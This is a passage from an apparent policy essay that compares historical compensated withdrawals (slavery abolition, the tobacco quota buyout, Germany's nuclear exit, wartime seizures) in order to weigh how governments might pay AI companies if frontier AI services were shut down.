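Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* argues that no price would have persuaded slaveholders to accept emancipation, because they wanted power over other people as well as income. After the war, Southern states passed Black Codes to restrict freed people's lives and work, and later built a system of segregation that was economically costly. This is hard to explain if white Southerners only wanted money. The article concedes that nobody ever offered the Confederacy a price, so its answer is a guess. Still, the congressmen's objection to a change in their "social system" also suggests that money was not the only concern, and they came from states where slavery mattered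 less to the economy than it did further south.

In Britain, by contrast, Parliament could legislate without each colony's agreement on the price. The planters lived thousands of miles away and had far fewer votes in Parliament than Southerners had in Congress. Congress did not need local agreement in Washington either, because it governed the District directly. Both successful buyouts compensated owners who could no longer block abolition, or could not block it for long. Owners who could still refuse a buyout did so, even at the price offered in Delaware.

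### Brazil paid nobody

Brazil ended slavery without compensating owners. Princess Isabel, ruling as regent for her father, Emperor Pedro II, signed the Golden Law on 13 May 1888, freeing the roughly 700,000 people still enslaved. By then thousands had already fled the plantations, and many owners had fewer and fewer enslaved people left to sell.

Planters who had supported the monarchy felt betrayed, and many went over to the republicans. Brazilians mockingly called them "republicans of May 14", the day after the law was passed. On 15 November 1889 army officers overthrew the emperor, and few of his former supporters defended him. The officers had grievances of their own, so the lack of compensation was probably only one cause of the monarchy's fall.

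The new republic did not pay the former owners either. In 1890 its finance minister, Rui Barbosa, ordered officials to burn the government's slavery records. Many historians believe he did this partly to prevent claims for compensation. Slavery did not return, which suggests that an unpaid withdrawal can last even if anger over it brings down the government responsible. Politicians deciding whether to pay will care about staying in power as well as making the withdrawal last.

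### Whether it is right to pay the wrongdoer

The moral objection to these schemes is that slaveholders had no right to the people they held and so lost nothing that deserved compensation. Beckles argues that Parliament classified Africans as property to justify the payments. History Workshop adds that compensation confirmed the owners' respectability and gave them the means to start again in Victorian Britain. The freed people received no money and had to do up to six more years of forced work.

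A defender of compensation can reply that paying a ransom does not imply that the kidnapper owns the hostage. The £20 million came to about £25 for each person freed. If the payment brought abolition forward by even one year, it spared more than 800,000 people another year of slavery, which they would have had to endure if Britain had refused on principle to pay.

The strength of the case for compensation depends on how long abolition would have taken without it, which nobody can establish. The planters' lobby was strong enough to win a very large sum, so it could probably have delayed the Act. But for about a decade it had expected to lose, which suggests a delay of years rather than generations. Even a few more years of slavery would have been terrible for the people still enslaved, and on balance the case for paying something seems strong.

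That argument does not excuse the rest of the scheme. Paying owners did not prevent Parliament from also paying the freed people, or from borrowing more instead of imposing the apprenticeship. If Parliament imposed the apprenticeship partly to win the owners' consent, it made the victims of slavery keep working for their former owners under a bargain in which they had no say.

The resentment has lasted much longer than the owners' opposition. In 2018 the Treasury tweeted that the £20 million was spent "to buy freedom for all slaves in the Empire" and that living taxpayers had helped to pay it. AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans* recounts that Caribbean leaders condemned the tweet as dishonest and immoral, and the Treasury deleted it. Scott (2018) reports that Beckles accused Britain of hypocrisy for resisting calls for reparations to the descendants of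 enslaved people while it was still paying off the debt it had taken on to compensate slave owners.

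## Tobacco: the 1998 settlement and the 2004 buyout of growers

In the American tobacco settlement of 1998, cigarette manufacturers agreed to pay the states and went on selling cigarettes, whereas British slaveholders had been paid to give up what they claimed to own. The buyout came in 2004, when Congress arranged payments to growers and landowners for a government-created right to sell tobacco leaf. People often confuse the two deals, perhaps because the manufacturers financed both. Neither took cigarettes off the market, so tobacco is a poor guide to what a withdrawal costs. It is more useful for studying how to finance a buyout without taxpayers' money and whether people stop resisting regulation once they have been promised payment.

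### What the manufacturers paid and what they gained

The states had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. In November 1998, 46 of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with four tobacco companies, which promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. In return, the states settled "with finality all Released Claims" against the companies, according to R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024). Individual smokers could still sue.

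The payments have no end date, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains. In simplified form, the formula is:

annual payment = base amount × inflation factor × sales factor

The inflation factor grows by at least 3% a year. The sales factor shrinks when the largest companies sell fewer cigarettes than they did in 1997. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told state lawmakers in 1999 that payments would fall to zero if Americans stopped smoking. During the negotiations, she said, Philip Morris had projected that the market would shrink by 30% in ten years (North Dakota Legislature). On that projection, the inflation factor would be at least 1.34 after ten years and the sales factor about 0.70, so the payment would be about 94% of the base amount. The states could therefore expect a fairly steady income if smoking declined slowly,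 but would lose most of it if smoking declined quickly. They would also save on health care if people stopped smoking, though much of that saving would come later.

Payments also fall if manufacturers outside the agreement take business from those inside it, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute*. This gave the states a reason to impose costs on the signatories' cheaper rivals. A presentation by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2020), an advocacy group that opposes the industry, lists this among the companies' goals, along with avoiding judgments that could bankrupt them, continuing to sell, and making payments they could cover by raising prices.

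The companies accepted limits on how they advertise and promote cigarettes (National Cancer Institute, *Evaluating ASSIST*, 2020). They had to give up cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, but they could still market in other ways. In 2005 they spent more than $13 billion on marketing, according to findings in Congress's 2009 tobacco bill (Congressional Record, 2009).

The money may also have weakened the states' efforts against smoking. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia in four years between 1999 and 2006. When a state's annual payment per resident rose, its score on an index of tobacco control tended to fall. The method accounts for lasting differences between states, such as whether they grow tobacco, but other changes during those years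 could also explain the result. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that payments linked to sales made states less eager to reduce smoking.

### Why 37 attorneys general helped Philip Morris

An Illinois lawsuit showed the states' interest in the industry more clearly. In March 2003, in *Price v. Philip Morris*, Judge Nicholas Byron awarded $10.1 billion to smokers who said the company had misled them about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, Philip Morris had to post a bond covering the judgment, costs and interest, which Byron set at $12 billion. The company warned the states that posting the bond would make it miss its next settlement payment. It was then making a little over half of all the annual payments (Washington State Attorney General).

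About $2.5 billion was due on 15 April. Attorneys general from 37 states filed a brief asking Byron to set a bond that would "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states" and to protect the Illinois smokers (Washington State Attorney General). They took no position on whether the company had deceived anyone, but in effect officials who had sued the industry five years earlier were helping its largest company against its customers.

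Borrowing had made the states more vulnerable. Some had sold investors the right to future settlement payments for cash, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2002) had already criticized. According to a 2003 press article reposted by Reclaim Democracy, the verdict put several new bond sales in doubt. California had planned to raise $2 billion toward its deficit, and New York $4.2 billion. Kansas wanted $175 million, more than enough to cover that year's $105 million budget shortfall. A state that has already sold its payments outright passes the risk of default to investors, but one that still needs to sell, or that has also pledged its own taxes, as New York planned to do, has a direct interest in the company's survival.

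The threat may have been exaggerated. Jeffrey Harris, an MIT economist who testified for the smokers, said Philip Morris could raise prices to pay for the bond (Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the warning blackmail and said the company should first cut its marketing, dividends and share buybacks.

California did not sign the brief, although it stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. Neither did New York, Florida, Texas or Illinois itself. The attorneys general also told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment (California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*).

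Byron halved the bond in April. An appeals court ruled in July that he had to follow the state's rule, and he restored the $12 billion bond in August, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. In September the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it to a $6 billion note plus $800 million in deposits. The court overturned the verdict in 2005. The states' brief may have had little influence on the courts, but it shows how payments tied to a product can give a government a reason to protect the company that makes it.

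### What the growers sold

The 2004 buyout concerned quotas, which were rights to sell tobacco. From the 1930s, the federal government kept the price up by limiting how much tobacco farmers could sell. Each year it set a national total and divided it among quota owners. In most tobacco states, nobody could sell the main types of leaf without a quota. If no buyer at auction offered more than the support price, a growers' cooperative bought the leaf with a government loan and tried to sell it later. In 2004 the support price was $1.69 a pound for flue-cured tobacco and $1.87 for burley, the two main American types.

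Owners who no longer farmed could keep their quota and rent it out. By the time of the buyout, growers rented more than half of burley quota and about two-thirds of flue-cured quota, according to *The Post-Buyout Experience*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009).

The system was failing by then. High prices had led manufacturers to buy abroad, and the foreign share of the tobacco in American-made cigarettes rose from 38% in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2004. Between 1996 and 2004 the government cut burley quota by 54% and flue-cured quota by 47%. Growers with expensive barns and machinery bid up rents on the remaining quota. Quota owners wanted compensation for a shrinking asset, and many growers wanted to stop paying rent. As with Spain's coal mines, the industry was already in decline.

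Growers had also been receiving money because of the 1998 settlement, which required manufacturers to address the harm to tobacco farming. In 1999 the manufacturers agreed to pay $5.15 billion over 12 years into a trust fund for growers and quota owners.

The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act, signed in October 2004, ended quotas and price supports starting with the 2005 crop. Quota owners received $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, in ten equal annual installments (Congressional Research Service (2005)). A farmer who owned 10,000 pounds of quota and grew the crop received $100,000. If he rented the quota, he received $30,000 and the quota's owner received $70,000. Recipients could arrange with a bank to take a smaller lump sum in place of the installments.

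The buyout payments came to about $9.6 billion. The Act also ended about $2 billion in future trust fund payments, so the net gain to growers and quota owners was closer to $7.6 billion. Growers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had stayed outside the quota system, so they lost their trust fund money and received nothing from the federal buyout.

Dohlman and colleagues report that $7 a pound equaled 16 years' average rent for flue-cured quota and 21 years' for burley. The payment seems generous for a right that had lost about half its volume in eight years, though less so because it was spread over a decade. At 5% interest, the installments were worth roughly $5.50 a pound at the start.

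Most recipients did not grow tobacco. About 358,000 landlords and almost 57,000 farm operators were eligible. One quota owner, an interior designer in California who had moved from North Carolina in 1962, stood to receive about $120,000 (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Passes Big Tax Breaks*). In the Senate, Don Nickles of Oklahoma objected that 85% of recipients were not farmers. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky answered that every quota owner owned at least part of a farm (Congressional Record (2004)).

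### Making the manufacturers pay

McConnell could also tell the Senate that taxpayers would not pay for the buyout. For ten years, the Act charged tobacco manufacturers and importers a quarterly levy based on their market shares. Federal rules in the eCFR capped the total at $10.14 billion. Half a billion dollars of that was for growers' cooperatives and disposing of surplus leaf.

Leaf prices fell by more than 20% in the first year, which offset a small part of the manufacturers' levy of roughly $1 billion a year. At the new prices, the American leaf they used in 2005/06 cost about $150 million less than it would have at the old ones. Because every manufacturer had to pay the levy, each could raise its prices with less fear of losing customers to rivals, and smokers probably bore much of the cost. Philip Morris had endorsed a buyout before Congress passed one, according to the Congressional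 Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

A levy suits this kind of buyout because the people who pay it are not the ones who give something up. It also spares legislators the large initial cost that defeated the 1985 farm proposal. But the tobacco levy could run for ten years only because Americans kept buying cigarettes, and a levy on AI firms would also depend on continued sales.

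### Farms and output after the buyout

*Policy Reform in the Tobacco Industry* (Foreman and McBride, 2011) reports that about 63% of flue-cured growers and 56% of burley growers stopped growing tobacco within a year of the buyout. The buyout did not cause all of these exits. Many struggling growers had kept planting because they expected a buyout that would pay active producers, and they quit together once it came. Farm numbers had also been falling for decades as machinery reduced the need for labor and growers combined their quotas (USDA Economic Research Service).

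Output fell much less than the number of farms. According to Dohlman and colleagues, production of the two main types fell 28%, from 814 million pounds in 2004 to 584 million in 2005. By 2008 it had regained about half of that loss, reaching 701 million. Flue-cured acreage was almost back to its earlier level, while burley acreage was still down by more than a third. The remaining farms were much larger. The average grower of flue-cured tobacco planted 32 acres of it in 2004 and 84 in 2007.

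Production halved between 1997 and 2004, then fell another 14% over the next four years, which was no faster than the earlier decline. Cheaper leaf and a weaker dollar helped exports. Congress bought the quota, and anyone could then grow as much tobacco as they liked, wherever they liked. It was not trying to reduce tobacco growing, and it did not require anyone who took the money to stop. The next two decades were harder for some regions. Fewer than 1,000 farms in Kentucky still grew tobacco 20 years after the reform, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Crop cashed out?*.

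### Whether the buyout ended opposition to regulation

Growers had long joined the cigarette companies in opposing tobacco control. In 2009, less than five years after the buyout, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. The legislative history gives little evidence that the payments had ended the growers' opposition.

Supporters of regulation had wanted to pass both measures together. In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 for an amendment that combined a $12 billion buyout with FDA powers. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, credited an alliance of growers and health experts who believed that neither measure could pass alone (California Healthline's *Senate Passes Legislation To Allow FDA To Regulate Tobacco Products*). This is reasonable evidence that some growers would accept regulation in exchange for a buyout.

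The House had passed a buyout without FDA powers to regulate tobacco, and a committee of both chambers had to reconcile the bills. In October the committee kept the buyout and dropped the regulation. An amendment would have given growers $2 billion more and paid them over seven years instead of ten. McConnell, Senator Jim Bunning of Kentucky and two representatives from tobacco states voted against it because it included FDA powers (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-State Lawmakers Vote Against $2 Billion More for Growers* (2004)). Bunning called a buyout without FDA "the best of both worlds." Rejecting the amendment cost growers about $490 million in Kentucky and $796 million in North Carolina, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Wins, Kids Lose As Conference Committee Votes Down FDA Authority*.

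The health groups had lost their bargaining position, because once growers could count on their money, they and their representatives no longer had to offer anything in return. In 2009 the Senate voted again on FDA powers, with no money for growers in the bill. The votes below come from the two roll calls in the Congressional Record. The five main tobacco states are Kentucky, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia.

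| Senators voting | 2004, with a buyout | 2009, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Five main tobacco states | 9 yes, 0 no | 3 yes, 7 no |
| All other states | 69 yes, 15 no | 76 yes, 10 no |

Support collapsed in the tobacco states and rose slightly elsewhere. All four tobacco-state senators who voted both times switched from yes to no. If the buyout had ended opposition to regulation, we would expect support in those states to hold or grow. The votes suggest that money won support for a package that included it, but that the support did not last.

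A roll call is still a crude test, since senators do not always vote as growers would like. Some senators may also have backed the 2004 amendment only for the buyout, expecting the House to remove the rest. McConnell's vote in October fits that explanation. Party politics may have mattered too, since four Republicans from outside the tobacco-growing states also switched from yes to no.

The 2009 law passed for reasons that had little to do with the buyout. The industry was divided over FDA regulation, which Philip Morris favored and R.J. Reynolds opposed (Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Is Reached to End Price Supports on Tobacco*). Growers also had less to fear from the law than from a ban. The law exempted tobacco farms and barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero, according to the summary in Voteview's *111th Congress > Senate > Vote 207* (2009).

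The best evidence for the claim comes from state politics. Fallin and Glantz (2015), in *Tobacco Control Policies in Tobacco-Growing States*, used interviews, press reports and internal industry documents to study the same five states. They found that smoke-free laws advanced quickly there from 2003, after the alliance between growers and cigarette companies broke down. Glantz (2015), in *New paper, "Tobacco-control policies in tobacco-growing states"*, lists the buyout as one cause, with the 1998 settlement and the companies' growing use of foreign leaf.

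The change was already under way in 2003, so the 2004 buyout cannot have started it, though it may have sped it up. The buyout could have done this without changing any grower's mind, because the number of growers fell sharply afterward. It also ended a program that had given growers and quota owners a shared interest in Washington. A better test would compare the views of growers who received large buyout payments with those of growers in Pennsylvania, who were not eligible.

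## When the law requires payment: Germany's nuclear exit and Vattenfall

The second premise of a buyout is that someone can set a price in the time available, or postpone setting it. Germany postponed it when eight nuclear reactors had to close in August 2011, and the government did not agree on what to pay their owners until March 2021. Germany's highest court decided that the government owed compensation and for which losses, whereas the American tobacco buyout was a political bargain.

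### An agreed exit and two reversals

The German government and the power companies agreed on the country's first nuclear exit in 2000 and 2001, and a 2002 law put it into effect. Each plant received an allowance, which capped the electricity it could generate from 1 January 2000 onward. The allowances were based on an operating life of 32 years, long enough for owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. Companies could transfer unused allowances from older plants to newer ones. The law set no closing dates, so a plant that produced less each year could stay open longer.

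The allowances totaled about 2,623 terawatt-hours, or roughly 262 years of output from a single plant. RWE received an allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, which had stood idle since 1988 because of a flawed licensing procedure. In return, RWE dropped a lawsuit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its application for a new license. The companies had accepted an end to nuclear power in exchange for guaranteed production, at no cash cost to the government.

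In late 2010 a new government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" and extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, which added more than 1,804 terawatt-hours to the allowances. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium. By August the Bundestag, the German parliament, had canceled the extension and given every reactor a fixed closing date. Eight of the 17 reactors closed immediately, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, and the rest were due to follow by the end of 2022. The 2011 law offered the owners no compensation.

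### Why the exit was lawful

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law.

The judges first found that the plants were the companies' property but the operating licenses were not, because a license is only the state's permission to do something dangerous. The allowances were not separate property either, but they shared in the plants' constitutional protection because they determined how much an owner could use a plant.

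Next came the question of expropriation, for which the German constitution always requires compensation. The court held that the state expropriates something only if it acquires the property for itself or for someone else. Germany had acquired nothing. It had restricted how owners could use their plants, and under German law a restriction is not an expropriation even if it makes the property nearly worthless. (US law differs, since a severe enough restriction can count as a taking.)

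A restriction must still be proportionate, so the public benefit has to justify the burden on the owner. The companies objected that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, and that the Bundestag had judged the same risks acceptable only months earlier. The court replied that the Bundestag could respond to a change in public fears. When a technology has a very small chance of causing enormous damage, how much risk to accept is largely a political decision. A German government that restricted AI after a disaster abroad could make a similar argument. However, the court added that a change in public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments.

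### What the state still owed

The court treated the two sets of allowances differently, requiring no compensation for the 1,804 terawatt-hours added in 2010. The companies had done nothing to earn this addition, and the extension was too brief for owners to reorganize their businesses around it.

The 2002 allowances had stronger protection because they were compensation for the first exit, and the government had guaranteed that companies could use them. The new closing dates prevented two companies from using all of theirs. Vattenfall would be left with about 46 terawatt-hours that it could not generate, around 30% of its original allowance, and RWE with 36 to 42. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had spare capacity.

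Vattenfall and RWE could have tried to sell their unused allowances, but E.ON and EnBW were the only likely buyers and could largely dictate the price. The court found no good reason for treating the companies so unequally. Letting Vattenfall and RWE use up their allowances would have added only about eight and a half years of a single plant's output, compared with the original 262.

The state also owed companies some compensation for money they had spent on their plants because of the extension. This covered only spending between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and the moratorium of 16 March 2011. Lawmakers had encouraged this investment, and owners did not have to expect them to change their minds before the next election.

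The companies lost about 1,890 terawatt-hours of allowances, and the court required a remedy for less than 5% of that. It protected owners who had relied on specific commitments by the state, without entitling even them to full value, and did not award forgone profits in general. The Bundestag could pay the owners, let some plants run longer or arrange fair transfers between companies. It had until 30 June 2018 to choose, and the closing dates stayed in force in the meantime.

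The ruling suggests that a negotiated exit can make a later emergency closure more expensive. Suppose a government promises AI companies five more years of operation in return for an orderly withdrawal, then has to shut them down after one. Under rules like Germany's, the broken promise could be the companies' strongest grounds for claiming compensation.

### A compensation law that never took effect

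The Bundestag passed a compensation law in 2018. The environment ministry thought it was unlikely to cost more than €1 billion, according to *Germany Approves Draft Law On Compensation For Nuclear Operators* (Dalton, 2018). Vattenfall went back to court.

In September 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law had never taken effect. It was to take effect once the European Commission had either approved it under the EU's rules on state aid or made a binding declaration that it did not need approval. Commission officials sent only an informal letter, which was not binding, but the ministry mistakenly treated it as binding and announced that the law was in force.

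*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020) explains why the law would have been inadequate in any case. Companies had to try to sell their allowances on "adequate" terms before they could claim compensation, but they could not know in advance which terms would count as adequate, so they might have to accept a bad offer or risk getting nothing. The law also limited claims to half of the unused allowance at Krümmel and two-thirds at Brunsbüttel. Vattenfall owned both plants jointly with E.ON, and the court found the rules for dividing the allowances too vague. Germany still had no valid compensation law nine years after the closures.

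### The price of a megawatt-hour

On 5 March 2021 the government and the four companies announced a settlement of about €2.428 billion. The environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gives the breakdown.

| Company | Unused allowances (€ million) | Wasted investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
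| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

Both Vattenfall and RWE received €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could not generate. Part of Vattenfall's money came from its competitor E.ON, which bought 13 terawatt-hours of its allowance at €13.92 per megawatt-hour. The government paid the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour. Including E.ON's payment of €181 million, Vattenfall received about €1.6 billion.

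The Bundesumweltministerium's report to a Bundestag committee, *Bericht des BMU zu TOP 14 der 109. Sitzung* (2021), explains how the ministry estimated the profit that a typical operator could have made. Officials took market prices for electricity, subtracted the costs of a real nuclear plant and converted the yearly surpluses into a present value. The result was €23.25 after tax, or €33.22 before tax at a 30% rate. An accounting firm checked the calculation and found the result appropriate. The companies did less well on their wasted investments, receiving about half of the €280 million they had applied for.

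In *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* (2021), Irrek, a professor of energy management, thought the price for the allowances was far too high. He started from an average electricity price of €43.11 per megawatt-hour and subtracted cash costs of €27.52, based on the published accounts of the Brokdorf nuclear plant. That left a lost surplus of €15.59 before tax, less than half the agreed price. At that rate, the government would have paid a little under €1 billion for the allowances instead of €2.285 billion. But Irrek called this a rough estimate. It used simple averages, did not discount future income and relied on a single plant's accounts.

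The energy industry association BDEW saw the settlement as saving taxpayers money, because the government had not paid the allowances' full 2011 value plus ten years' interest. The valuation date matters because nobody in 2011 knew what electricity would sell for over the next decade. Compensation based on 2011 forecasts reflects what owners expected to earn, while using later prices brings it closer to what they would actually have earned.

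### Vattenfall's second case

Vattenfall had also taken Germany to international arbitration. The Energy Charter Treaty, in force since 1998, protects foreign investors in the energy sector. If a government breaks the treaty's rules, an investor from another member country can seek damages from a panel of arbitrators without going through that government's courts. RWE, EnBW and E.ON could not bring such a claim against Germany because they were German companies.

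In May 2012 Vattenfall filed a claim for €4.7 billion at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. According to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, the company alleged breaches including indirect expropriation and unfair treatment. Interest had raised the claim to about €6 billion by 2019. Three private arbitrators would decide the case, and according to a Bundestag document, no appeal was possible.

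Arbitration could give Vattenfall compensation that German law would not. Hoffmann (2021), in *Über Richten und Schlichten*, explains that German law normally requires no compensation for a restriction on the use of property, whereas arbitrators may treat a severe restriction as an indirect expropriation and award the property's full market value. An owner in Germany must also challenge the law itself before seeking compensation, but an investor can claim money under the treaty without doing so.

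The two sides disagreed about how to calculate the loss. At a hearing in November 2020, Germany argued that Vattenfall had inflated its claim by using prices expected before the event, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Battle on Two Fronts*. Vattenfall replied that Germany's failure to pay anything after so many years showed why the company had needed arbitration.

Arbitration was no faster than the courts. The Constitutional Court gave its main ruling less than five years after Vattenfall's complaint, while the arbitrators still had not decided the case after almost nine years. By April 2021 Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defense, including €8.8 million on forensic accountants. The arbitrators closed the case in November 2021 because of the settlement, without ruling on whether Germany had broken the treaty.

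### Whether arbitration raised the price

The environment ministry told the Bundestag committee that the arbitration had not influenced the amount. Hoffmann suspected that the arbitration had served for years as a threat and put pressure on the negotiations.

The best evidence for the ministry's position is that Vattenfall and RWE received the same price per megawatt-hour, although only Vattenfall had a treaty claim. If Vattenfall had used the arbitration to win a premium, we would expect its price to be higher. But the Constitutional Court had already condemned the unequal treatment of competing companies, so the government may have felt obliged to offer RWE whatever it offered Vattenfall. The threat of arbitration could then have raised the price for both.

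The final cost was also more than twice the ministry's 2018 estimate. Hoffmann's suspicion could explain this, but so could the court's 2020 ruling, which rejected the restrictions in the earlier law and strengthened the companies' bargaining position. The arbitration probably gave Germany another reason to settle, but the available figures don't show whether it raised the price, or by how much.

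In *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, Boué (2021) argues that Germany should have kept contesting the claim instead of settling. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled against arbitration under an investment treaty between two EU countries. Two days before the settlement, one of that court's advisers concluded that EU law also barred claims between EU investors and EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty. Boué, who works on arbitration cases at a law firm, thought Vattenfall might therefore win an award it could not enforce.

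But winning the arbitration would not have made the exit free for Germany, because the Constitutional Court had already ordered it to provide a remedy. Boué also concedes that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. This makes the settlement look less like a surrender, but also suggests that Vattenfall gave up little by dropping its claim.

### The Dutch refuse to pay

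The Netherlands took the approach that Boué recommended. A 2019 law banned burning coal for electricity by 2030 and provided no general compensation for plant owners. The German companies RWE and Uniper sued in the Dutch courts and began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*.

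The Dutch government asked a court in Cologne to declare RWE's and Uniper's arbitration over the Dutch coal phase-out inadmissible, because the dispute was between companies from one EU country and the government of another. The court did so in September 2022, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later upheld the decision in RWE's case. Uniper had to drop its claim as a condition of a bailout (GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022)). RWE gave up its claim after the German rulings, according to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*.

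The companies also lost in the Netherlands. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague held that the ban interfered with their property but was proportionate, and that the owners could have foreseen it. The Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag) agreed in its *Arrest van 24 juni 2025* (2025), which concerned RWE, and in a parallel judgment on Uniper.

The Dutch government did pay RWE €331.8 million for a separate, temporary limit on coal power in 2022 (SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*). The difference may be that the coal ban gave owners years to adjust, while the limit restricted production at much shorter notice. An emergency shutdown of AI would be more like the limit. A government could improve its legal position by warning companies well in advance that it might order a shutdown, which would make it harder for them to claim that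 they had relied on being allowed to operate.

The Dutch victory over arbitration depended on EU law, which governs disputes between EU investors and EU states. A government that shut down data centers owned by companies from outside the EU would not necessarily have this defense. Its risk of arbitration would depend on which investment treaties it had signed and whether they covered the owners.

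### What Germany bought

Vattenfall's two reactors had been closed for almost ten years when it agreed to the settlement, and Mülheim-Kärlich had produced no electricity for more than thirty. The money cannot have persuaded the owners to accept the 2011 law, because nobody had promised them any at the time. In return for payment, the companies agreed to end all their legal proceedings and bring no new ones (German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*), and the closing dates did not change.

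This case therefore offers little evidence on whether compensation wins consent, but it does show that a government with enough votes can close an industry, lose partly in court and still keep the plants shut. The agreement also removed a large legal risk. Vattenfall alone had claimed €4.7 billion before interest, and the government paid it about 30% of that. Environment minister Svenja Schulze said the overall price was "significantly lower than the energy suppliers' original demands", according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*.

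The court's role also matters for the commitment problem. In 1862, the border-state congressmen refused to rely on a future Congress to pay slaveholders, whereas the German companies had a constitutional court that could order the legislature to act. But the court did not set an amount, and the companies had to sue again when the first compensation law failed. An AI company that expected a similar wait would be right to discount a promise of "appropriate compensation".

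Electricity was at least fairly easy to value, because other plants kept selling it after the reactors closed. By 2021, negotiators could look up ten years of market prices. If a government shut down all frontier AI services, the market for them would disappear too, leaving no later prices from which to estimate what the companies would have earned.

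## Emergency seizure and shutdown: acting first and paying later

Germany took almost ten years to agree on a price for its reactors, partly because its lawmakers had not planned to pay at all. A government can also deliberately postpone setting the price. During the Second World War, the United States often took over private property within a day and left the amount of compensation to be decided later. Lawyers call this requisition, the compulsory use or acquisition of private property in an emergency.

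On 8 June 1942, the U.S. government asked a court for temporary use of building space that General Motors occupied. The judge granted immediate possession the same day, and the company had cleared the space by 19 June, as the Supreme Court recounts in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). The compensation trial came afterwards.

Seizing or shutting down a company first and paying later would suit an AI emergency, because nobody has to value the company before acting. But US law requires payment for only some kinds of government action, so an owner who obeys at once may later get no compensation.

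### When the government takes over a business

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The clearest case of a taking is physical possession. On 1 May 1943, with miners threatening a nationwide strike, President Roosevelt ordered the Interior Secretary to take over coal mines. The government required every mine to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!" Under the seizure orders described in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, each mining company's president stayed on as operating manager for the United States.

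One operator, Pewee Coal, sued over the losses it made during more than five months of government control. In 1951, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the seizure was a taking, but Pewee received only $2,241.26, about 6% of its $36,128.96 operating loss. The award was mainly for higher wages paid to comply with a labor board's decision. Four justices would have awarded nothing because they thought Pewee had not shown that the seizure had cost it any money.

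The Army's takeover of a laundry in Omaha raised the harder question of what a business is worth. The government filed its request on 21 November 1942, and the Army moved in the next day. It washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946, keeping most of the 180 employees, while the family that owned the laundry had to stop serving its own customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, or $252,000 in all, and about $46,000 for damage to the plant. The family also wanted payment for the customers it had lost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), three years after the Army left, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government might owe money for the value of those customers, and sent the case back for a lower court to work it out.

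The opinion defines the value an owner can claim as the price another buyer would pay for the property. Owners get nothing extra for personal attachment, and the government does not have to pay for what it gained. If nobody trades similar property, the court has to make an informed guess at the price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. An AI executive who believes deeply in the technology could therefore expect, at best, what an ordinary investor would have paid.

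The family could claim compensation for the loss of its customers only because the Army had taken over the whole business. A government that takes just a building leaves the owner free to serve the same customers somewhere else, so it owes nothing for them. According to the opinion, courts had applied this rule even to an owner who had nowhere else to go. If a government permanently seized data centers, it might owe their owners for the buildings and chips but not for the AI business that could no longer run there. A company valued mostly on its future sales would then go uncompensated for most of its loss.

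### When the government only forbids a use

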